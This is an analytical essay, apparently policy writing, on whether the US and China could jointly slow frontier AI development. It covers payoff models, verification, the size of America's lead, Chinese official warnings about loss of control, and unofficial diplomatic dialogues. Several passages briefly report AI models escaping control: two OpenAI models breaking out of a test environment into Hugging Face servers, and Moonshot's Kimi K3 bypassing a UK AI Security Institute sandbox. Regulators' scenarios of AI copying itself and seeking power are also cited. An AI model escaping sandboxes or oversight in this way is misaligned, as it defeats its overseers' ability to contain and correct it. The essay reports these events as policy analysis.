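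Verification, meaning technical or physical means of checking that the other side keeps an agreement, helps mainly by reducing how much a country loses if the other side cheats. Suppose America slows, China secretly races, and inspectors discover this a quarter of the way through the agreed period. America then resumes racing. Its payoff is 0 for the first quarter of the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.5, which lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-third.

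If racing alone is worth 5, America would rather race even if it were certain that China would slow. Mutual verification can change this too. A country caught cheating a quarter of the way through gets 5 for that quarter and 2 afterwards, an average of 2.75, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which America does better to slow if it thinks the chance that China will slow is above 29%.

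| Assumption | Both slow | Race alone | Both race | Slow alone | Chance of reciprocation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Checks limit the loss from slowing alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level suffices |
| Prisoner's dilemma with checks on both sides | 4 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 29% |

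These calculations assume that a cheater's advantage disappears once the other side starts racing again. If a few months of secret racing could win the contest, discovering it a quarter of the way through would be too late.

Andrew Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* adds that cooperation requires trust on both sides. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. But even a trustworthy state won't cooperate if it thinks the other side is untrustworthy. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China's leaders would prefer mutual restraint, and a 70% chance that, if they do, they would trust America enough to try it. The chance that they reciprocate is then 56%, below the two-thirds that America needs in the basic game.

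Mistrust of America is easy to find in the Chinese response. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This is the same fear of slowing alone that Americans have about China. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also treat mutual distrust as the obstacle, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone would not help.

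Kydd's remedy is a costly signal, a concession that a trustworthy state would make but that would require an untrustworthy one to give up too much. He uses it to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions on arms persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. To apply this to AI, suppose America puts the chance that China is trustworthy at 50%, and thinks a trustworthy China would make some concession 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. Seeing the concession would raise the estimate to 80%. A speech about keeping AI under human control would raise it much less, because either kind of government could make one without giving anything up.

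### Decisive strategic advantage

The case for a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on the idea that a lead in AI could become permanent dominance. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means enough technological superiority for complete world domination. According to the article, a superintelligence might provide this advantage by crippling an enemy's military command systems through cyberattacks, or by improving itself so quickly that nobody could ever catch up with its owner's science.

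Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. The three ideas depend on one another. If AGI arrived slowly, rivals would have time to respond, and coming second might be no worse than in most other technologies.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts the decisive advantage. He told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let China destroy America's nuclear capabilities and hold it in permanent subservience. If they are right, slowing alone might do America great harm without ending its independence. The payoff for slowing alone would then be higher than the 0 in the tables, and the payoff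 for racing alone might not exceed the payoff for mutual restraint.

Doubts about decisive advantage make a prisoner's dilemma less likely but don't rule it out, because an ordinary military or commercial lead might still be worth more to one side than mutual restraint. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges a related assumption, that transformative AI would spread through a country's economy and armed forces almost immediately. A model has to reach factories, weapons and people trained to use it before it can change the military balance, and the longer that takes, the less a few months' lead in models is worth.

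In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. This question is awkward for anyone who makes the full four-step argument, because the first step is that AI may escape human control, while the large prize for being the only country to race depends on the winner keeping control. A person can consistently believe both, for instance by thinking that American labs would handle the danger much better than Chinese ones, but winning is worth less the more likely loss of control is.

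*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this tension as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner chose, the more likely a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster that harms everyone.

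In this model, more teams and more enmity tend to raise the risk of disaster. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" is close to maximum enmity, if he meant it literally. Some people in China feel similarly. Shengyu Liu, a DeepSeek engineer, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

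Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. The teams in their model cannot make agreements, so the finding doesn't show that verifying an agreement would be a mistake. But it suggests that inspectors should reveal whether each side is complying and as little as possible about how close it is to winning.

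### What executives' silence adds

The *p* in the calculations above is the chance that whoever decides in China would slow down in return. It may have little to do with the chance that Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu privately worries about catastrophe.

Suppose the Party-state would reciprocate 50% of the time if it made the decision, while the companies would reciprocate 40% of the time if their executives were worried and 10% of the time if they were unconcerned. If there is a 90% chance that the Party-state decides, then *p*, the probability of reciprocation, is 49% with worried executives and 46% with unconcerned ones. Proof that every executive was unconcerned would therefore barely change the case for slowing. If the companies were certain to make the decision, the same proof would cut *p* from 40% to 10%.

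If Chinese executives are silent because they are unconcerned, their silence therefore supports the argument against slowing only to the extent that companies control the pace. If they are silent because they can't speak freely, their silence isn't evidence of indifference, so it gives no reason to lower *p*. But it doesn't show that China would slow down either. Worried executives may race anyway, as Amodei and other worried American executives do. And a government that can stop executives from discussing a slowdown can probably also decide whether one happens, so their private worries matter less.

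If the "not yet" reading is right, the executives it describes will be least willing to slow down when American labs, whose models are more advanced, first want to. An American offer to slow down might fail in 2026 and succeed a year later with the same people in charge. This timing also matters only if companies have a say in the decision.

Silence affects verification more directly. If an American lab secretly broke a promise to slow down, there would be a real risk of an employee saying so, as publicly as Jacob Coxon spoke when he left Anthropic. A Chinese employee would have more to fear from speaking, particularly if the secret programme had official approval. If Chinese executives are silent because they are constrained, which is the more sympathetic reading, an agreement with China would be harder to check, because outsiders could expect fewer whistleblowers and would have to rely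 more on inspections and technical evidence.

### How far America could slow alone

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

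The best public estimate of America's lead is about the same length. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days, counted from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it widened by a day every day afterwards because no better open-weight model appeared.

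Other measurements suggest a slightly longer lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks models can handle to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. None of these figures measures the gap between countries exactly. They leave out unreleased models in both countries, and a Chinese company might have a proprietary model better than Kimi.

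By simple subtraction, a 90-day wait would use up almost the whole 93-day lead, and a 60-day wait would leave about a month. This calculation relies on the doubtful assumptions that waiting 90 days delays American progress by 90 days and that Chinese progress doesn't slow at all.

Most research would continue during the wait, because American labs could still train models, run experiments and use older AI systems to help. Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They show that the wait would not simply set America back by its own length, and that the delay grows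 as one model after another has to wait.

If America slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, because Chinese labs rely partly on following American ones. Martin Chorzempa describes them as fast followers, which implies that they can't copy an advance until someone has made it. They may also depend on American models more directly, through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms do this with closed American models. In a paper on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic attributes how close Chinese labs are to American ones to distillation, talent and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in stressing the part of their success that derives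 from others' work.

If an American delay also delays China by some share of its length, America's lead shrinks only by the difference. The table shows how much of a 93-day lead would remain. A negative number means that China is ahead.

| Delay to American progress | Lead if none of it passes on | Lead if half of it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33 days | 63 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 48 days |
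| 150 days | −57 days | 18 days |
| One year | −272 days | −90 days |

Nobody has measured the share, and it probably falls over time. At first a follower can keep closing the gap by studying what the leader has already released. The follower slows down only as it runs out of things to copy, so the lead might shrink quickly and then settle near zero.

The wait could even help the follower. If an American company sold access to a new model during the wait, a Chinese lab could distil from it before the company's own researchers could use it to improve the next one. Withholding the model from customers for the same period would prevent this, but the company would lose revenue.

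America's lead in computing power is a better reason for confidence. Thompson describes China as significantly behind in compute and data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide dataset and China 15%, although the dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Compute matters more as AI takes over AI research, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

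Amodei's answer to the China objection relies on this advantage. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the answer as saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for this purpose. In the assurance game, export controls raise America's payoff from slowing alone, so it needs less trust to slow down. But they may also lower the chance that China reciprocates. Beijing has read the combination of slowdown and chip controls as containment, and in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that America offer to give up the threat of throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

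Export controls are therefore a sound complement to a short unilateral slowdown, which needs little Chinese cooperation, but a more doubtful one to a long slowdown, which needs a lot. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is four to eight times Raschka's estimate of America's lead. If America delayed by a year, Chinese labs would have to be delayed by about nine months for the two countries to be level.

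Lifland thinks even that would not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. He comes close to accepting that America can't slow down enough unless China does, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Johnson. He would have America pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes. If it failed, how much of its lead America lost would depend on how soon it could tell.

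### The hawkish reply

Hawks can accept this arithmetic and still oppose the wait. A 93-day lead on a benchmark is small, and a single Chinese release can cut it by a month or more. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the leader's advantage compounds, so a month lost in 2027 may matter more than one lost in 2024. The lead also gives America time to respond in an emergency. On this view, America should first widen the lead by moving faster and denying China chips, and slow down only when it has evidence of a specific danger. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes this kind of strategy as maximum acceleration with maximum denial, though he thinks it rests on an incomplete understanding of the competition.

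Some hawks also care about what each country would do with victory. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes the view that if America or China establishes a decisive lead, that country's values will spread. An American who holds this view could see a safe Chinese victory as a disaster even without expecting China to conquer anyone. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump's claim that whoever wins AI, wins.

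The hawks' argument requires only a modest chance that decisive strategic advantage is real, so doubts about it don't settle the matter. In the assurance game with verification, slowing alone has a payoff of 1.5, and America does better by slowing if China is more than 33% likely to reciprocate. If there is also a 10% chance that slowing alone leads to permanent subjugation, with a payoff of −10, the average payoff from slowing alone falls to 0.35 and the threshold rises to 62%. Someone who thinks Sheehan is 90% likely to be right could reasonably still be a hawk.

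But the same reasoning applies to loss of control. If American racing also carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −10, whether or not China races, America's payoff from racing falls from 2 to 0.8 when both race and from 3 to 1.7 when it races alone. The threshold drops to 16%. A hawk who takes unlikely disasters seriously has to explain why subjugation by China deserves more weight than loss of control, and a supporter of slowing has to explain the reverse. Johnson and Bessent have argued mainly about China, and Trump has called the danger of losing control a hoax.

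The hawkish case is much stronger against a year-long unilateral slowdown than against a wait of 60 to 90 days. A year would probably put China ahead unless Chinese labs depend on American work more than anyone has shown. The shorter wait would shrink America's lead somewhat, but the government could shorten or suspend the wait if Chinese models began to catch up. That safeguard works only if someone in Washington tracks the gap closely, including unreleased models from both countries' labs, and the government would lift the wait in time.

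## Whether the Chinese state would slow AI development

Chinese officials have said much more than Chinese executives about AI escaping human control and about American proposals to slow down. The Party-state would probably decide whether China slows, so its statements and rules are more direct evidence than executives' silence. That evidence is mixed, because Beijing attacks American calls for restraint but its regulators have been planning for loss of control since 2024.

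### The replies to Amodei

The Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence that China won't slow AI development, although people who hold that view often cite it. On 14 September 2026, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security, an argument almost any Chinese diplomat would object to. In the remarks the newspaper quotes, Guo neither denied that people could lose control of AI nor said how China would respond to a proposal to slow down on equal terms.

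Global Times reporters accused the American executives of using safety to protect their market dominance, and found several Chinese analysts who agreed. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that stricter testing and outside audits would slow latecomers more than the established leaders, who can absorb the cost. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth at Anthropic look like responsible leadership. Amodei's essay came out the day after news that the company hoped to raise $100 billion in a share offering.

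These complaints are about who proposed the slowdown and on what terms. The complaint about terms has some merit, since Amodei's plan includes chip controls meant to keep China behind. None of the complaints implies that AI is safe, and the same reporters accepted that there are legitimate safety concerns that need global discussion. On 10 September, a few days before attacking the slowdown, Global Times also relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

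Gao Wen's remarks are harder to explain away because he objected to slowing AI development in general. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a South China Morning Post report. He added that China should not restrict AI development "simply because of one concern or another", and that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. That objection would apply as much to an equal slowdown as to an American-led one. But Gao is an adviser, so his remarks are better evidence of the advice China's leaders receive than of their decisions.

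China's economic plans may be better evidence than either man's words, because officials have to act on them. Under the AI+ initiative, the State Council (China's cabinet) wants the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. SCSP adds that local officials have their own incentives to build computing infrastructure and show that people are using AI.

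However, these targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. China could in principle freeze its best models at their present level and still reach 90%. The targets are therefore strong evidence against a slowdown in adoption but weaker evidence against a limit on building more powerful models. But widespread use also brings in revenue and computing capacity that can go towards the next model.

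### Official warnings about loss of control

China's regulators first described losing control of AI in September 2024, in a safety framework produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. They wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and eventually competing with humans for control. In the September 2025 version, they added that AI's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap". They also made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website described as a guard against threats to human survival. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes both versions. SCSP reports that the latest framework, from September 2026,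 also includes the risk of losing control, along with biological risks from AI.

The frameworks are guidance, so companies can ignore them without breaking the law. Regulators have been more specific about agents, which carry out complex tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The government has since commissioned a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng Fanzhe, 2026), a commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily.

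At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). Chinese officials tend to organise their work around the leader's phrases, so the speech makes it easier for a regulator to justify working on loss of control.

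In the same speech Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. The website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a commentary on this line, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It argued that AI needs both qualities, because stability alone would be stagnation and speed alone would be recklessness. The dangers it listed were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, so officials can evidently repeat Xi's language about steadiness without having runaway AI in mind.

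The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* in mid-November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, but the article doesn't call for slowing AI development. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some translate the key phrase more loosely as "intelligence burst".

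The article differed markedly from what the Party's theoretical press had printed a few months earlier. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* that AI is a tool of production and not another kind of mind, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. The essay ran in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Soon afterwards, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. The incident may have changed minds in Beijing, but these are different writers in different outlets, and editors may have just printed a range of views.

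### How a worried government can refuse to slow

Several of the Chinese writers who take loss of control seriously also argue against slowing down. Zhong concludes that the answer is to speed up governance, and certainly not to refuse to develop AI. He also asks leading companies around the world to proceed with caution and fit their models with guardrails, which is about as close as these writers come to asking for restraint. Meng says safety and development were never an either-or choice.

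Any of three beliefs would make their position consistent. The first is that regulation can catch up with the technology, so developers don't need to wait for it. The second is that open models are safer because more people can inspect them. Meng cites the Hugging Face break-in, which the site's engineers investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after the guardrails on several closed models hindered them. The third is that American AI is the danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. If he is right, slowing China's AI would leave the country less able to defend itself.

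American hawks reason much the same way about China, and some of them also worry about losing control of AI. So even if the warnings in *Qiushi* are sincere, they don't show that China would slow down.

Meng does not address a weakness in the example of open models. Defenders can inspect these models, but anyone can also modify them. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox run by the UK's AI Security Institute, so the Chinese government can no longer treat escaping models as a purely American problem. It could still decide that the remedy is better domestic testing.

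### Control and speed

Chen's essay, in a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration, is an unusually full public account of how China's security services think about AI. He set out six categories of risk and began with political security. Hostile forces, he wrote, could use synthetic audio and video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and deepen social divisions, and one convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

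SCSP concludes from this that the two countries are having different arguments. Americans argue about how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, the main dispute is between officials who want to keep AI from weakening the Party's control over information, data and social order, and officials who want the economy to adopt it quickly.

SCSP places the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign espionage and domestic political security, on the side of control. It places the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, on the side of speed. The latter two are central to carrying out AI+. The division is rough, since the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content and all four bodies answer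 to the same Party leadership. A smaller group of researchers and officials works on frontier risks, but appears to have far less authority. SCSP also finds little sign in published military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes it easier for the two kinds of concern to merge. The surrounding words show which is meant, so *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), a People's Daily article of 1 December, uses *anquan* both for tests of a model's behaviour and for the national interests that China must protect abroad. The word is also in the Ministry of State Security's name, which makes it natural for the ministry to treat AI *anquan* as its responsibility.

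Chinese has a much clearer term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). A text that contains it is better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than one that contains only promises of *anquan*. The 2025 framework uses the term in its principle on preventing loss of control. Zhang's article uses it too, though he lists it beside deepfakes, data misuse and hallucination. He heads a provincial academy of social sciences, so his article is a sign of how institutions below the national level have taken up Xi's July speech, not a statement of national policy.

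Xi's phrase "human control" leaves open whose control he means, a question SCSP raises. An official could satisfy the phrase by making sure chatbots obey the censors. But even officials who care only about the Party's power have reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control, because the Party couldn't control it either. If they came to think that stronger models might escape the Party's control as well as a company's, they could begin to favour restraint in development. Chen's essay does not call for such restraint, since he wants China to build up its own technology.

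### Four things called slowing

The claim that China won't slow down covers at least four different policies, and Beijing's record on them varies a lot.

| Policy | What it would do | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| General pause | Stop all companies from building stronger models for a time | Rejected in substance by official commentary and senior advisers |
| Cap on frontier training | Limit the computing power used for the strongest models, or how fast they improve | Hostile to the American proposal, but silent on an equal one |
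| Gates before release | Keep a model from the public until it passes an assessment | Already practised |
| Bans on particular uses | Forbid AI in certain tasks | Already practised in some fields |

Nobody seems to have formally offered Beijing a general pause, and Amodei did not propose one. But a pause would conflict with nearly everything Chinese officials and advisers have said about development, so Beijing would probably refuse unless something changes.

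Whether China would accept a cap on frontier training is much less clear. When Amodei suggested coordinating such limits with authoritarian governments, the Chinese response attacked his motives and terms. Officials have not publicly said whether they would accept a cap that treated China and the United States alike. There is little sign of a domestic cap. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These would be strange things to say in public if the government had privately told companies to avoid self-improving AI.

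The nearest Chinese equivalent to a cap is a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers must not accept. The framework has some official weight because the government backs the laboratory, but it doesn't bind private companies.

China's attitude to a cap on AI development may depend on the cap's form. A ceiling on computing power would stop American companies first, because they have much more of it, and would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. A limit on the rate of improvement would preserve America's lead. The Chinese government therefore has a self-interested reason to prefer the ceiling, and the American government has one to prefer the rate limit. If either government refused one kind of cap, that would be weak evidence about whether it would accept the other kind.

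China has gone further than the United States in imposing checks before AI products are released. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, during a race to catch up with ChatGPT, but did not open it to the general public until regulators had approved it at the end of August, more than five months later. In his December article, Zhang Hongshi urges stricter pre-release checks, with safety assessments, testing and entry controls for high-risk applications and lighter treatment for the rest. ChinaTalk cites a July Reuters report that regulators were also considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, which would restrict who can use a model but not how powerful it becomes.

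These checks do restrain developers, but they cover only part of what worries Amodei. The interim rules of 2023 exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese lab could use an unreleased model to build a stronger one without being subject to those rules. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would apply to such internal use. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed anything like the evaluators with employee-like access that Amodei wants inside each company.

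China also bans some uses of AI. Its 2022 rules for online medicine forbid AI to stand in for a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically. Zhang wants more such bans, set out in lists of prohibited uses. These bans can prevent serious harm in hospitals, but they do little to slow model development. A ban on using AI to design its own successors would slow it more, because it would work much like a cap on frontier training.

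### What China did in 2011

China has put safety ahead of rapid growth in technologies it considered strategic. On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear power plants and ordered safety inspections. It resumed approvals in October 2012, under stricter standards and only for sites on the coast. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, the government reduced train speeds and temporarily suspended approvals for new railway projects.

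China took both measures without waiting for other countries to agree to match them. In the nuclear case, its leaders were willing to learn from an accident that happened abroad. Both programmes later grew enormously, which suggests that the leadership can treat a pause as a way to protect long-term development.

AI differs from these cases in two important ways. The accidents of 2011 were visible, deadly and easy to understand, while people who fear loss of control of AI want governments to act before anything comparable happens. And China did not think a rival could gain permanent dominance while it inspected its reactors. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a mild test of whether a foreign AI accident would have the effect Fukushima had. Chinese commentators used it to call for faster governance and to promote open models, not to call for a pause. A worse accident might have a different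 effect, but the fear of falling behind would still discourage a pause.

### What the refusal implies

Beijing's attack on Amodei's plan is only weak evidence that it would reject other plans. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that we began with a 50% chance that the Party-state would join some form of verified mutual slowdown. A willing government would probably still have attacked this plan over its terms, say 90% of the time, while an unwilling one would certainly have attacked it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the chance falls only to 47%. Gao's remarks should lower it further and the *Qiushi* article should raise it a little, though it is hard to say by how much.

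If Beijing refused an equal and verifiable offer to slow AI development, that would be much stronger evidence that it is unwilling to do so. If a willing government would refuse such an offer 20% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time, a refusal would lower the chance that Beijing is willing from 50% to 18%. Beijing has not faced that choice, partly because Washington doesn't want to make such an offer. In November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

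In the basic assurance game, America would need a 67% chance that China would slow down too before slowing down itself, so a 47% chance would be too low. If inspections limited what America would lose by slowing down alone, it would need only a 33% chance, and 47% would be enough. On these numbers, America's decision depends less on the Foreign Ministry's reply than on whether the two countries can check on each other.

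## What unofficial dialogues are worth under each explanation

American and Chinese experts don't need to wait for either government to ask before working out how their countries might check on each other. Track 2 talks include only private experts, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials. Chinese executives who say nothing about catastrophe in public might also speak frankly in these closed meetings. This is most plausible on the constraint reading, but the pressures that keep executives quiet in public can also apply in private.

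### How a meeting works

Think tanks or universities in the two countries usually convene Track 2 meetings together, often with foundation funding. Delegates are typically former officials, retired military officers and academics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a fairly typical meeting, four days of talks in Beijing about the digital economy. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed chips, AI and mobile networks off the record, then issued joint recommendations and a list of delegates. Outsiders can therefore see who came and what both sides could accept, but not who argued for what.

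Many dialogues use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that a multinational AI forum met under this rule in July 2026. The rule gives speakers some protection from journalists and the other side's politicians, but it doesn't stop a government from asking its own citizens what they said.

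Ideas reach officials mainly through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting on military AI in May 2024. The American delegates saw Pentagon officials beforehand and arranged to see them again afterwards. One delegate, a former official, said people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the same happened on the Chinese side.

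The talks can be concrete. In one exercise in the same series, delegates imagined that an algorithm's mistake had caused one invented country's weapon to kill another's pilot. They quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show that it had tested the weapon carefully. They then drafted standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents.

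Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can take ideas back to their governments themselves, but their presence gives an executive another reason to be careful. The Chinese side at one such dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 included government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

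The most durable of these channels links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS counts 14 rounds of talks so far. The organisers recall in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the Americans approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chairs CISS, at a conference in Beijing in July 2019, and the two sides held their first round that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, feared that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, with no channel for explaining its intentions.

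Delegates have discussed how AI identifies military targets, whether its use complies with international law, and how to reduce risks at each stage of a system's life. They found early on that they were using the same words differently, so they wrote a glossary, published in August 2024. In 2026, members of both delegations co-wrote the Brookings paper *AI risks from non-state actors*. Most of this work concerns how armed forces or criminals might use AI, rather than whether a company could lose control of a model it is training.

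The organisers also claim some influence on presidents. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said that the talks found agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. The order of events is consistent with influence, but both governments had ample reason of their own to endorse the principle, and the pledge required little of them. An anonymous delegate to the separate series that met in Thailand said that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2 talks, because officials need to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to their leaders. That reason is plausible, but he was describing the success of a project he took part in.

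Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the first official AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. That credit means less if Ryan Hass of Brookings is right that the meeting was "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations.

Hass made that remark in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded in July 2026. He also asked his fellow delegate David Edelman, as sceptics do, why people outside government should expect to achieve anything. Edelman answered that they explore ideas rather than policies, that governments can deny any connection with the results, and that serving officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues. He conceded that a Track 2 meeting can never claim better access than an official one, but hoped that it could at least contribute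 better ideas. Hass added that some rounds had seemed to achieve nothing and others had achieved a lot.

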